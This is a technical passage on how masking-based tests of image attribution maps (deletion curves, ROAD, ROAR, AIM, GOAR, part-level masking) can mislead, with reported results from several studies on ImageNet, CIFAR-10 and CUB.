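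Zhu and colleagues checked the results on 1,000 ImageNet images with a detector that tries to tell altered images from ordinary ones. The table gives the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. ROAD, which the next section explains, fills masked pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
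| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Protocol of Gevaert and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.668 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, but the best simpler method on each network came close. With 100 diffusion steps, FUD took about four seconds per image and map on the transformer.

The ranking of attribution methods also changed. ISA, which searches for important features in repeated rounds, had the best insertion score (0.568) of the eleven methods tested but came second to last under FUD. BIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from an image on the classifier's decision boundary, rose from fifth place to first. Zhu and colleagues consider the new ranking more trustworthy because the images are more natural. They didn't test it on images where the important parts are known in advance.

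They also count it in FUD's favour that confidence falls steadily as the mask grows, and they treat plateaus as a sign of an unreliable test. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50, a measure of steady decline rose from 0.22 to 0.69. This argument is harder to accept because a classifier with redundant evidence should produce a plateau, as the six-part example showed. A test that removed all plateaus would hide the difference between redundant and additive reliance.

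They also report that FUD's images resemble the originals more closely than other masked images do. This can be a fault in a masking test, because a fill that reproduces the original has removed nothing. The push away from the class should prevent the worst cases, but the classifier's gradient can produce small patterns that lower the score without looking like another object. The curve would then be too steep.

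FUD also removes pixels in only one order, lowest-ranked first, so its curve shows whether the top-ranked parts are sufficient but not whether they are necessary. Zhu and colleagues warn that testing the unimportant features on their own would amplify adversarial effects from the gradient.

### Borrowing from an adversarial copy

*AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) deliberately uses the kind of pattern that is a risk for FUD. It first makes an *adversarial* copy of the whole image, with small changes designed to make the classifier wrong. It does this in ten steps, each of which changes the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Hsieh and colleagues limit the changes so that the copy stays close to the original but accuracy on fully altered images falls to about chance.

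To mask a part, AIM replaces its pixels with the corresponding pixels from the copy:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $M$ is 1 for masked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The test masks between 5% and 50% of the image in both orders and records accuracy. For highest-first masking, Hsieh and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy at each step by the loss when everything is masked, and then average over the steps. A value of 0.5 means that the partial masks did half as much damage as the complete one.

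The table gives the averages over three image data sets and three convolutional networks. Interpolation here is a version of ROAD.

| Ranking | Zero fill | Interpolation | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Random order | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

With zero fill, masking in random order did as much damage as masking in Grad-CAM's order. Integrated Gradients appeared to be the best ranking of the three, perhaps because its top-ranked pixels are scattered and scattered zeros spoil the texture. With either of the other fills, both methods clearly beat random order, and Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients.

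Hsieh and colleagues also check for bias in the fill by testing whether masking a random ranking from the top does as much damage as masking it from the bottom. Zero fill passes this check on images, with a difference of −0.001, even though its random masks do a lot of harm. The check misses this harm because reversing a random order gives another random order, so damage common to all scattered masks cancels out. The high values in the table are a better sign of bias.

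They also measured whether the two masking orders rank the attribution methods alike. AIM gave the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings across images, sound recordings and brain signals, but interpolation did better on ImageNet for all three networks. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.76 for interpolation, 0.49 for AIM and −0.62 for zero fill, so with zeros the methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. Some disagreement is legitimate, because one order tests necessity and the other sufficiency, but a reversal this strong suggests a problem with the fill.

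AIM avoids large unnatural patches, but it doesn't remove the part. The woodpecker's head is still there, under a faint pattern that lowers the classifier's score for "woodpecker". The test shows where the classifier is easiest to attack, which may not be where it finds its evidence. Part of the drop in score comes from evidence that the masking added, as with the flipped pixels in Bach and colleagues' handwritten digits. AIM may still be useful for comparing attribution maps, but a steep AIM curve is weak evidence that a classifier relies on a few parts.

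### What a generated fill measures

Realistic fills raise a further difficulty, because they change the question. Let $x_S$ be the visible parts of an image and $c$ a fixed fill. A fixed fill and a generated fill then measure different quantities:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S, c) \qquad v_{\text{gen}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid x_S\,\right]$$

The second is the classifier's average score over all the ways the hidden parts might plausibly look, given the visible ones. It measures how the classifier responds when some plausible part is present, not when the part is missing.

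The classifier in the earlier example uses only the woodpecker's head. A program that fills in the hidden head from the rest of the bird will usually paint a woodpecker's head. Suppose it does so 90% of the time when only the head is hidden, and 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the time as the other parts are hidden too. The average curves are as follows.

| Parts masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
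|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, neutral fill | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head only, generated fill | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Six equal parts, neutral fill | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

When a program generates the fill for masked regions, the classifier that needs a single part has almost the same masking curve as one that adds up six equal parts. The gradual slope depends on how well the program can predict the bird's head from the rest of the bird, so it doesn't show how many parts the classifier relies on.

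Picard and colleagues describe a worse case, based on the well-known classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. The map correctly ranks the snow first, the experimenter masks it, and the program paints new snow. When the mask reaches the dog, the program may paint snow there too, adding more of the evidence the classifier uses. The curve then stays high, and the test misses the kind of shortcut it should reveal. In another of their examples, a scattered mask and a compact one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so two very different maps would have received similar deletion scores.

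The generated version is more useful for other purposes. For example, replacing the head with other plausible heads is a sensible way to test whether a classifier depends on the details of this particular head. FUD pushes the replacement away from the class, so it tests whether the visible parts are enough when the rest of the picture suggests something else. A low score can mean either that the visible evidence was weak or that the new content pointed strongly to another class.

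A fill's bias matters less when it works against the result. If the woodpecker's score collapses even though a program could have painted in another head, an unnatural fill is an unlikely cause. If the score stays high when black squares cover the top-ranked parts, weak masking is an unlikely explanation unless black happens to resemble the bird. The ranking may still be wrong, however. A collapse under black squares or a flat curve under generated fill is much weaker evidence, because the fill alone could have produced it.

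## What a mask's shape reveals, and what retraining changes

If a classifier is confused by unfamiliar grey patches, one remedy is to train it on pictures that contain them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) built the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network trained on partly grey pictures can learn that grey carries no information, so a fall in its accuracy should come from the lost evidence rather than the unfamiliar fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness for this reason. However, retraining replaces the network that the map was meant to explain, and the new network can learn to recognize classes from the masks themselves.

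### Remove and retrain

The test works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

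Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on two smaller sets of food and bird photographs. They also ranked pixels with an edge detector that does not use the network, and ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. They made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

The ImageNet results at the most extreme setting are below. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient map that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

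| Ranking | Accuracy without the top 90% | Accuracy with only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%. Removing a random 90% of the pixels lowered it by only 13 points if the network had been trained on such images. Without retraining, the same masking cut accuracy to 0.5%. Most of that drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, because most of the information was still there. A tenth of a 224 by 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71 by 71 image, and random removal leaves them spread over the whole scene.

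After retraining, three widely used maps did worse than random order. Without retraining, they had seemed to work because accuracy fell quickly for all of them. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random order, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

Networks trained on only the tenth of pixels that Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reached about 70% accuracy, and so did networks trained on only the tenth it ranked lowest. Both results were well above the result for a random tenth. This is odd, because a ranking that only separated useful pixels from useless ones should not beat random order at both ends. The outline of the removed area probably also helped the networks classify the images.

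### What any network could still learn

Suppose every picture of a woodpecker shows a head and a wing, either of which is enough to identify the bird, and the original network learned to use only the head. An accurate map ranks the head first. Masking the head makes the original network fail at once, which correctly shows concentrated reliance. A new network trained on pictures with the head masked learns to use the wing, and is almost as accurate as the original was on unmasked pictures. The resulting flat ROAR curve looks like redundant reliance, but it reflects redundancy in the pictures, since the original network uses only the head.

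A steep ROAR curve is more informative. If networks trained without a few parts cannot learn the task, the remaining pixels probably hold little usable evidence, so the original network's accuracy must also have depended on the missing parts. This assumes the failure was not due to a bad training run, which is why Hooker and colleagues trained five networks each time.

They acknowledge the change of network and the problem of redundancy, and defend the test with an artificial example. They fitted a linear model by least squares to data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, then deliberately removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

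The example can also support the opposite conclusion. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance, so a least-squares model generally gives the 12 "uninformative" features some weight, which subtracts that disturbance from the other four. The original model used these 12 features, and removing them broke it. A retrained model could cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. The test without retraining correctly identified what the model used, while ROAR correctly identified where the data held information on the class.

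Hooker and colleagues accept that ROAR can fail for algorithms that ignore some inputs entirely, but consider it valid for deep networks, where every feature can contribute. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, because nothing guarantees that a trained network uses every relevant feature in proportion to its real value. Features it overlooked remain in the altered images, where the retrained network can find them.

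They also attribute part of the poor performance of common maps to negative scores. Suppose a classifier gives "woodpecker" a logit of 2 and "hoopoe", another bird with striped wings, a logit of 0, so the probability of "woodpecker" is 0.88. Revealing the striped wing adds 1 to the woodpecker's logit and 3 to the hoopoe's, which makes both 3 and lowers the probability to 0.50. An accurate map of the probability therefore gives the wing a negative score, so masking the highest-scoring parts first leaves the wing in place. But the stripes are very useful to a new network that has never seen the head, because they narrow the choice to two birds.

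Cai and colleagues illustrate the effect with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the features removed. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores gave an accuracy 6% below that for random removal, so the map no longer looked worse than chance. Earlier results from Hooker and colleagues fit this explanation. Squaring the scores, which also removes the sign, made all three common maps slightly better than random order, but the gain was far too small to explain the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

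As a remedy, Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retrain only the network's last layer. Using a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time makes this about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the original question, because a network whose earlier layers never learned to detect wings cannot start using them. The new last layer could still learn from the mask's outline if the earlier layers respond to it.

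### Reading the class from the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain how a mask's outline can reveal the class. For example, in a task with two classes, the object might be on the left of the picture in one class and on the right in the other. A good attribution map highlights the object, and the experimenter covers it in grey. A retrained network can then classify the picture by which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly on the test.

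They describe the problem with *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If two classes are equally common, one bit about the class allows perfect accuracy and zero bits allow only guessing. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The term on the left is the evaluation outcome, meaning the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The terms on the right are:

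- *Feature information*, $I(C;x'\mid M)$, is what the altered image adds about the class once the mask is known. The test is meant to measure only this.
- *Mask information*, $I(C;M)$, is what the mask reveals about the class on its own.
- The *mitigator*, $I(C;M\mid x')$, is what the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the mask is plainly visible in that image, it adds nothing, and the mitigator is zero.

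The following values, in bits, apply to the left-or-right task if the mask covers the object exactly and the background looks the same everywhere.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Indistinguishable from background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The mask is equally informative in both cases, and neither contains any feature information because the object is gone. A fill that hides the mask prevents a network from using the mask's information. No fill can hide the mask perfectly in a real photograph, but a less visible fill should bring the outcome closer to the feature information.

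Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no image pixels. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. When they filled the masked pixels with the mean colour, a small network could identify the missing pixels almost without error, so the mitigator was close to zero.

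The 80% shows how much a network could learn from the masks alone. A ROAR network also has real pixels to use, so it may learn less from the masks. Changing the fill while keeping the masks the same gives a better estimate of how much it does learn from them.

### A fill that hides the mask

Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\right)$$

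The weights add to one. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another, so a program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognize the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours. The group calls this *noisy linear imputation*. The test that uses it without retraining is called remove-and-debias (ROAD).

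The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the half of the pixels ranked highest by the same smoothed version of Integrated Gradients.

| Fill | Retrained | Not retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 75.0% | 14.7% |
| Noisy linear | 67.5% | 45.6% |

The map and the masked pixels are the same in all four cells, yet accuracy ranges from 15% to 75%. With retraining, the linear fill lowers accuracy by about 7 points compared with the mean-colour fill. A network that can detect the mask in the mean-colour version could in principle compute the linear fill itself, so the linear version contains no less evidence about the object. The 7-point difference is therefore a rough measure of how much the visible mask helped. Without retraining, the linear fill raises accuracy by 31 points because the pictures look less strange.

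The linear fill also made the rankings from different versions of the test more similar. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under each version and computed rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
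| Retrained and not retrained, both highest-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, both lowest-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The high agreement in the last two rows supports leaving out retraining. Testing one map took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 1% of the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR.

The results were weaker on Food-101, a set of larger photographs. Skipping retraining still made little difference to the rankings. But without retraining, which is how ROAD works, the agreement between highest-first and lowest-first masking fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with the linear fill. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on this data set were often so close together that small differences could change the ranking.

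Averaging neighbours works best when the missing pixels are scattered. If a mask covers a woodpecker's whole head, the averaging extends the colours at the edge across the gap and leaves a smooth patch with a fairly obvious outline. ROAD is therefore likely to hide masks over large semantic parts less well than masks over scattered pixels.

### A blurred map can score better

Hiding the mask does not remove every effect of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from a principle called the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal without consulting its source cannot add information about the source. Let $A$ be an attribution map of image $X$, $\tilde{A}$ the same map after blurring, and $Z$ the network and attribution method that produced it. Then

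$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

If a blurred map scores better, it cannot be because blurring added information about the network.

Song and colleagues use a simple example to prove that the ROAR score can improve even when processing a map destroys all its information about the network. Each picture has two pixels, which are black or white at random, and the class is the colour of the first. Some network-and-map pairs rank the first pixel higher and others the second, so the map shows which kind of pair produced it. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel and retrains the network. Accuracy falls to 50% for the first kind of pair and stays at 100% for the second. If every map is replaced with one that ranks the first pixel higher, accuracy always falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the map is now the same for every network.

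To test whether this matters in practice, they applied two simple filters to maps for house numbers, bird photographs and CIFAR-10 images. One filter was a slight Gaussian blur. The other was max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby. They made 81 comparisons for each filter and test, covering nine rankings, three data sets and three mask sizes.

| Test | Blur improved the score | Max-pooling improved the score |
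|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent because the same maps appear at several mask sizes. Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, probably because its maps are already coarse. Blurring can also legitimately improve a map. If the pixel scores are right on average but noisy, smoothing improves the ranking without adding information, so the inequality alone does not show that the higher scores are undeserved.

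Comparing two random masks avoids this objection, because neither contains any information about the network. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from the bird photographs, then retrained.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
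| Accuracy, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can reconstruct much of a bird from scattered pixels, but not from the margin around a large rectangle. A map therefore has an advantage in ROAR if its masks are compact. This is probably part of the reason SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that removed whole objects, did best. Masking scattered random pixels is also too weak a control for any map that highlights compact regions.

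Song and colleagues found the same pattern across the unblurred maps. They measured roughness by *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Depending on the data set and the share removed, roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Better maps might be smoother, so the correlation does not prove bias. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation next to the score.

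Researchers still use both tests to support new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path used by Integrated Gradients so that large structures appear before fine detail, which gives cleaner, less speckled maps. The method had the best overall ROAR result on CIFAR-10, with accuracy at about 30% after half the pixels were removed, and the best ROAD scores on ImageNet for all three networks tested. Both tests tend to favour smoother maps, so part of the improvement may come from mask shape. Kim and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the objects, which involves no masking, and their method again did best on average. This supports the claim that the maps show where the object is, but not necessarily that they show what the network used.

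### Removing a direction instead of pixels

Another criticism concerns the use of pixels as units. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) considers data in which any one of many pixels is enough to separate the classes. The retrained model's accuracy falls only once all of these pixels are removed, so a map that weights them correctly scores no better than one that weights them badly.

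GOAR subtracts the map from the image at increasing strengths, so every pixel changes in proportion to its score. A diffusion model then makes the result look natural, because a new network might otherwise recognize the class from the subtracted pattern. After retraining, the test counts how many images the network has misclassified at each strength or any weaker one.

On artificial data with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed a correct map with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR detected the deterioration, but ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level. They concede that removing pixels is acceptable when the aim is to rank individual pixels. GOAR never hides a part completely, so it is less useful for finding out how many parts a classifier needs.

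### Which problems remain without retraining

Retraining allows a network to rely on the wing instead of the head, or to find a new use for evidence that had a negative score. A fixed classifier can do neither, so if its curve is flat because of redundant evidence, it had already learned to use that evidence.

Mask leakage is weaker in a fixed classifier but doesn't disappear. The classifier can't learn to associate the position of a grey patch with a class, but it may still recognize a familiar outline, such as a grey patch shaped like a woodpecker. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that object-shaped masks can reveal the class this way and distort estimates of how much a network relies on the hidden object. The score then stays too high, which makes the curve too flat.

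A mask's compactness also still matters after retraining, but the direction of its effect can change. One large rectangle did far more damage than scattered pixels in the retrained networks, while scattered patches did more damage than a connected region in the fixed ResNet-50 that classified black squares as mazes and crosswords. A map that highlights compact regions can therefore look too good in one test and too bad in the other. A control that moves the same mask to a random place should avoid both errors.

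## Masking whole semantic parts

Experimenters usually plot masking curves by hiding pixels or square patches, but they can also mask named parts, such as a bird's head or a car's wheels. The curve then has perhaps six steps instead of hundreds, and each drop corresponds to one part. It is easier to use the finding that the score halved when the wheels were masked than the finding that it halved when the top 4% of pixels were. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, argue that people perceive images in concepts rather than pixels, so explanations should be tested at that level too.

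A short list of parts also makes an exhaustive test possible. Six parts have only $2^6 = 64$ combinations of visible and masked, so a researcher can run the classifier on all of them and find the steepest deletion curve and every minimal sufficient set without an attribution map. Masking whole parts also allows fewer adversarial patterns. Zhang and McMillan's optimiser could adjust its masks in fine detail until a black image produced the requested class, but an optimiser that can only hide or show whole heads and wings has far fewer masks to choose from.

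### From pixel scores to ranked parts

With more parts, or many images, an attribution map still saves work. The procedure is:

1. Obtain a mask for each part, from human annotation or from a program that discovers parts.
2. Pool the map's pixel scores inside each mask into one score per part.
3. Rank the parts by these scores and draw the deletion curve as usual.
4. Repeat with the parts in random order, and with masks of equal area on unrelated parts and in random places.

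The first step, outlining each part, is difficult even with annotated photographs. CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a widely used set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, marks each of 15 body parts with only a point, so the experimenter must still decide how far a wing extends. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) automate the outlining with three existing networks. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, selects concepts that fit the photograph, GroundingDINO draws boxes around them, and SAM turns each box into an outline. The program then discards masks that are very small or cover too much of the image, and merges near-duplicates. Even when the outline is exact, the shape of the hole left by a masked wing can still reveal the class.

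Pooling can use the sum or the mean of the pixel scores, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose a bird consists of a large body and a small beak, the classifier is additive and gives the whole bird a score of 0.60, and the map is exactly right.

| | Body | Beak |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4,000 | 200 |
| Sum of attribution (score lost when masked) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mean attribution per pixel | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

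The sum ranks the body first, while the mean ranks the beak first by a factor of ten. The horizontal axis determines which order gives the steeper curve. If the axis counts parts, the deletion area is 0.25 with the body first and 0.35 with the beak first. If it shows the fraction of the bird's pixels removed, the areas are 0.39 and 0.21 respectively. For any additive classifier with an exact map, ranking by sum gives the smallest area on the first axis and ranking by mean gives the smallest area on the second. The sum is better for finding the part whose removal would lower the classifier's score most, and the mean is better for finding the part with the most evidence per pixel.

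Errors in real maps affect sum and mean pooling differently. If an error adds 0.0001 to every pixel's score, the body's sum doubles to 0.80 but the beak's rises only to 0.22. Sum pooling therefore favours large parts when a map has small positive scores everywhere, as RISE maps do. Mean pooling is less reliable for small parts when the map is coarse. One cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024 pixels, so a 200-pixel beak gets its score from one or two cells that mostly cover other things.

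A compromise is to divide the sum by a power of the area:

$$s_P = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} a_p}{\max(r_P,\, r_{\min})^{\gamma}}$$

Here $a_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, and $r_P$ is the fraction of the image that part $P$ covers. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the sum, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the same ranking as the mean, except for parts smaller than $r_{\min}$. Eisenberg and colleagues include an optional correction of this kind in their classifier and use the lower limit $r_{\min}$ to stop tiny masks from dominating.

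### How much of the effect is part size

Larger parts usually contain more evidence, so a ranking can beat random order just by putting large parts first. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this on 3,000 CUB photographs. Their classifier encodes each image segment separately and combines the results. They removed a segment by setting its encoding to zero.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area | Answer kept with top segment alone | Answer changed without top five |
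|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |
| Random, matched in area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% | 15.7% |
| Largest first | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Model's own contributions | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |

On deletion, the model's ranking scores 0.111 better than random order but only 0.053 better than the area-matched control, so about half of its advantage over random order comes from segment size. Ranking by size alone does nearly as well as the model's ranking, even though it uses no information about how the classifier makes its predictions.

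In the last two columns, one segment is usually enough and removing five usually changes nothing. These results may overstate redundancy because the segments can overlap. If one segment outlines the head and another outlines the entire bird, removing the first leaves the head in the second. A researcher who wants to count the parts a classifier needs should use masks that don't overlap.

### Birds with removable parts

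Masking a part of a photograph also requires filling the masked area, and the fill can distort the curve. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by rendering artificial birds and rendering the same scene again without the part. Each of their 50 species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings on the same neutral body. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is an ordinary input for the classifier. The training target for such a bird divides the probability equally among all species that match its remaining parts.

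These targets determine the ideal deletion curve. The 50 species are a random sample of the 2,592 possible combinations, so one can calculate how many share the remaining parts. The table gives the resulting probability of the correct species, averaged over possible samples.

| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
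| Eyes, beak, feet, wings, tail | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

If a classifier had learned the task perfectly, masking one part would hardly change the probability it assigns to the species, because the other four parts usually identify it. A classifier whose probability fell to 0.30 without the tail would be relying on the tail far more than the task requires. Photographs have no such baseline, since nobody knows how much of the evidence for "woodpecker" is in the tail.

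Hesse and colleagues used the birds to judge attribution maps. They removed each part on its own, recorded how far the logit fell, and calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the map's part scores. Correctness, which this test measures, was a weakness of all 24 combinations of network and explanation method they tested. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show their relative importance.

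The test may exaggerate the problem. If removing one part barely changes a good classifier's output, the five drops may be small and close together, which makes their ranking unstable. Removing one part at a time also misses evidence that another part duplicates. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes each part acts individually, which may not hold for the real network. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so the same birds could be used to test them all without that assumption.

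### Wing concepts that depend on the head

Part masks can also test whether a model's explanations reflect how it makes predictions. A *concept bottleneck model* first scores human-named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the species from those scores. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the body part that each concept refers to and measured how the concept's score changed. As controls, they blurred unrelated parts and random areas.

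They tested two models. The first is deliberately limited to calculating each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The second is a *concept embedding model*, which stores a list of numbers as well as a score for each concept and can use both to predict the species. The control values in the table are calculated from the differences that Saralajew and colleagues report.

| Model | Drop, concept's own part | Drop, unrelated part | Drop, random area | Species prediction changed |
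|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| Concept embedding | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

Scores run from −1 to 1 in the constrained model and from 0 to 1 in the other, so the drops are comparable only within a row. In the constrained model, masking an unrelated part lowered the score about two thirds as much as masking the right one. The concepts would have looked well grounded if the random control had been the only comparison.

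In the constrained model, masking the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and changed 49.4% of species predictions. Masking other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135 and changed 13.9% of predictions. The model apparently used the head to score concepts about wings and tails. The highest-scoring patch was near the right place for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts.

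The training labels explain this behaviour. In the standard version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the wing isn't visible. A network can therefore predict "yellow wing" by recognizing the species from its head. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the model on labels made for each photograph, the figures became 59% for the head and 46% for the body. The head's large effect partly reflects how people labelled the data, rather than a general tendency of such networks to rely on heads.

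In the concept embedding model, hiding the beak hardly changes the score for "curved beak", yet masks of this kind changed 19.4% of the species predictions. Some of the information used to predict species bypasses the concept scores. A simple classifier that saw only those scores identified 69.7% of the species, compared with 76.9% for the full model. A deletion curve would be nearly flat for the concept score but could fall for the species score. Saralajew and colleagues don't report how often random masks changed predictions, so part of the 19.4% may come from the blurring itself.

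### Evidence that leaks between parts

Attribution at a part's location can also reflect evidence from elsewhere in the picture. In a vision transformer, each attention layer lets every token take in information from all the others, so after a few layers the token at the woodpecker's head may also describe its wing. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this effect metonymy, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for a related one.

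Researchers measured *part specificity* by predicting attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, from the features at one part. It is the average precision when the features come from the part the attribute describes, minus the average precision when they come from other parts. With *late masking*, the network processes the whole picture before the experimenter selects the features at one part. With *early masking*, patches can exchange information only with patches of the same part, from the first layer on.

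For DINOv3, a vision transformer, part specificity on CUB was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking. On CelebA, a face dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.036 and 0.266. With late masking, a bird's wing predicted the head's attributes almost as well as the head itself did. This is partly because a bird's head and wing often have related colours, a real correlation that early masking leaves in place. The difference between the two kinds of masking is therefore the better measure of leakage.

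Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied classifiers that state how much each region contributed to the answer. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that a classifier reports for region $n$ of the intact image. Let $A_n$ be the evidence it reports for that region when nothing else is visible, and $M_n$ the evidence it reports when only that region is masked. Their two leakage measures are

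$$\text{cross-part conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |A_n - E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

$$\text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |M_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns 4 units of evidence to the head and 2 to the wing. If it assigns 3 to the head and 1 to the wing when each is shown alone, a total drop of 2, conflation is 2/6, or 33%. If it still assigns 3 to the head when the head is masked and 1.5 to the wing when the wing is masked, retained evidence is 4.5/6, or 75%.

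Five existing part-based classifiers had conflation of 8% to 52% on CUB, depending on the classifier and the fill. Their retained evidence, the share of the evidence for a part that remained after the part was masked, was 62% to 108%. A value above 100% means that masking the parts increased the evidence reported for them.

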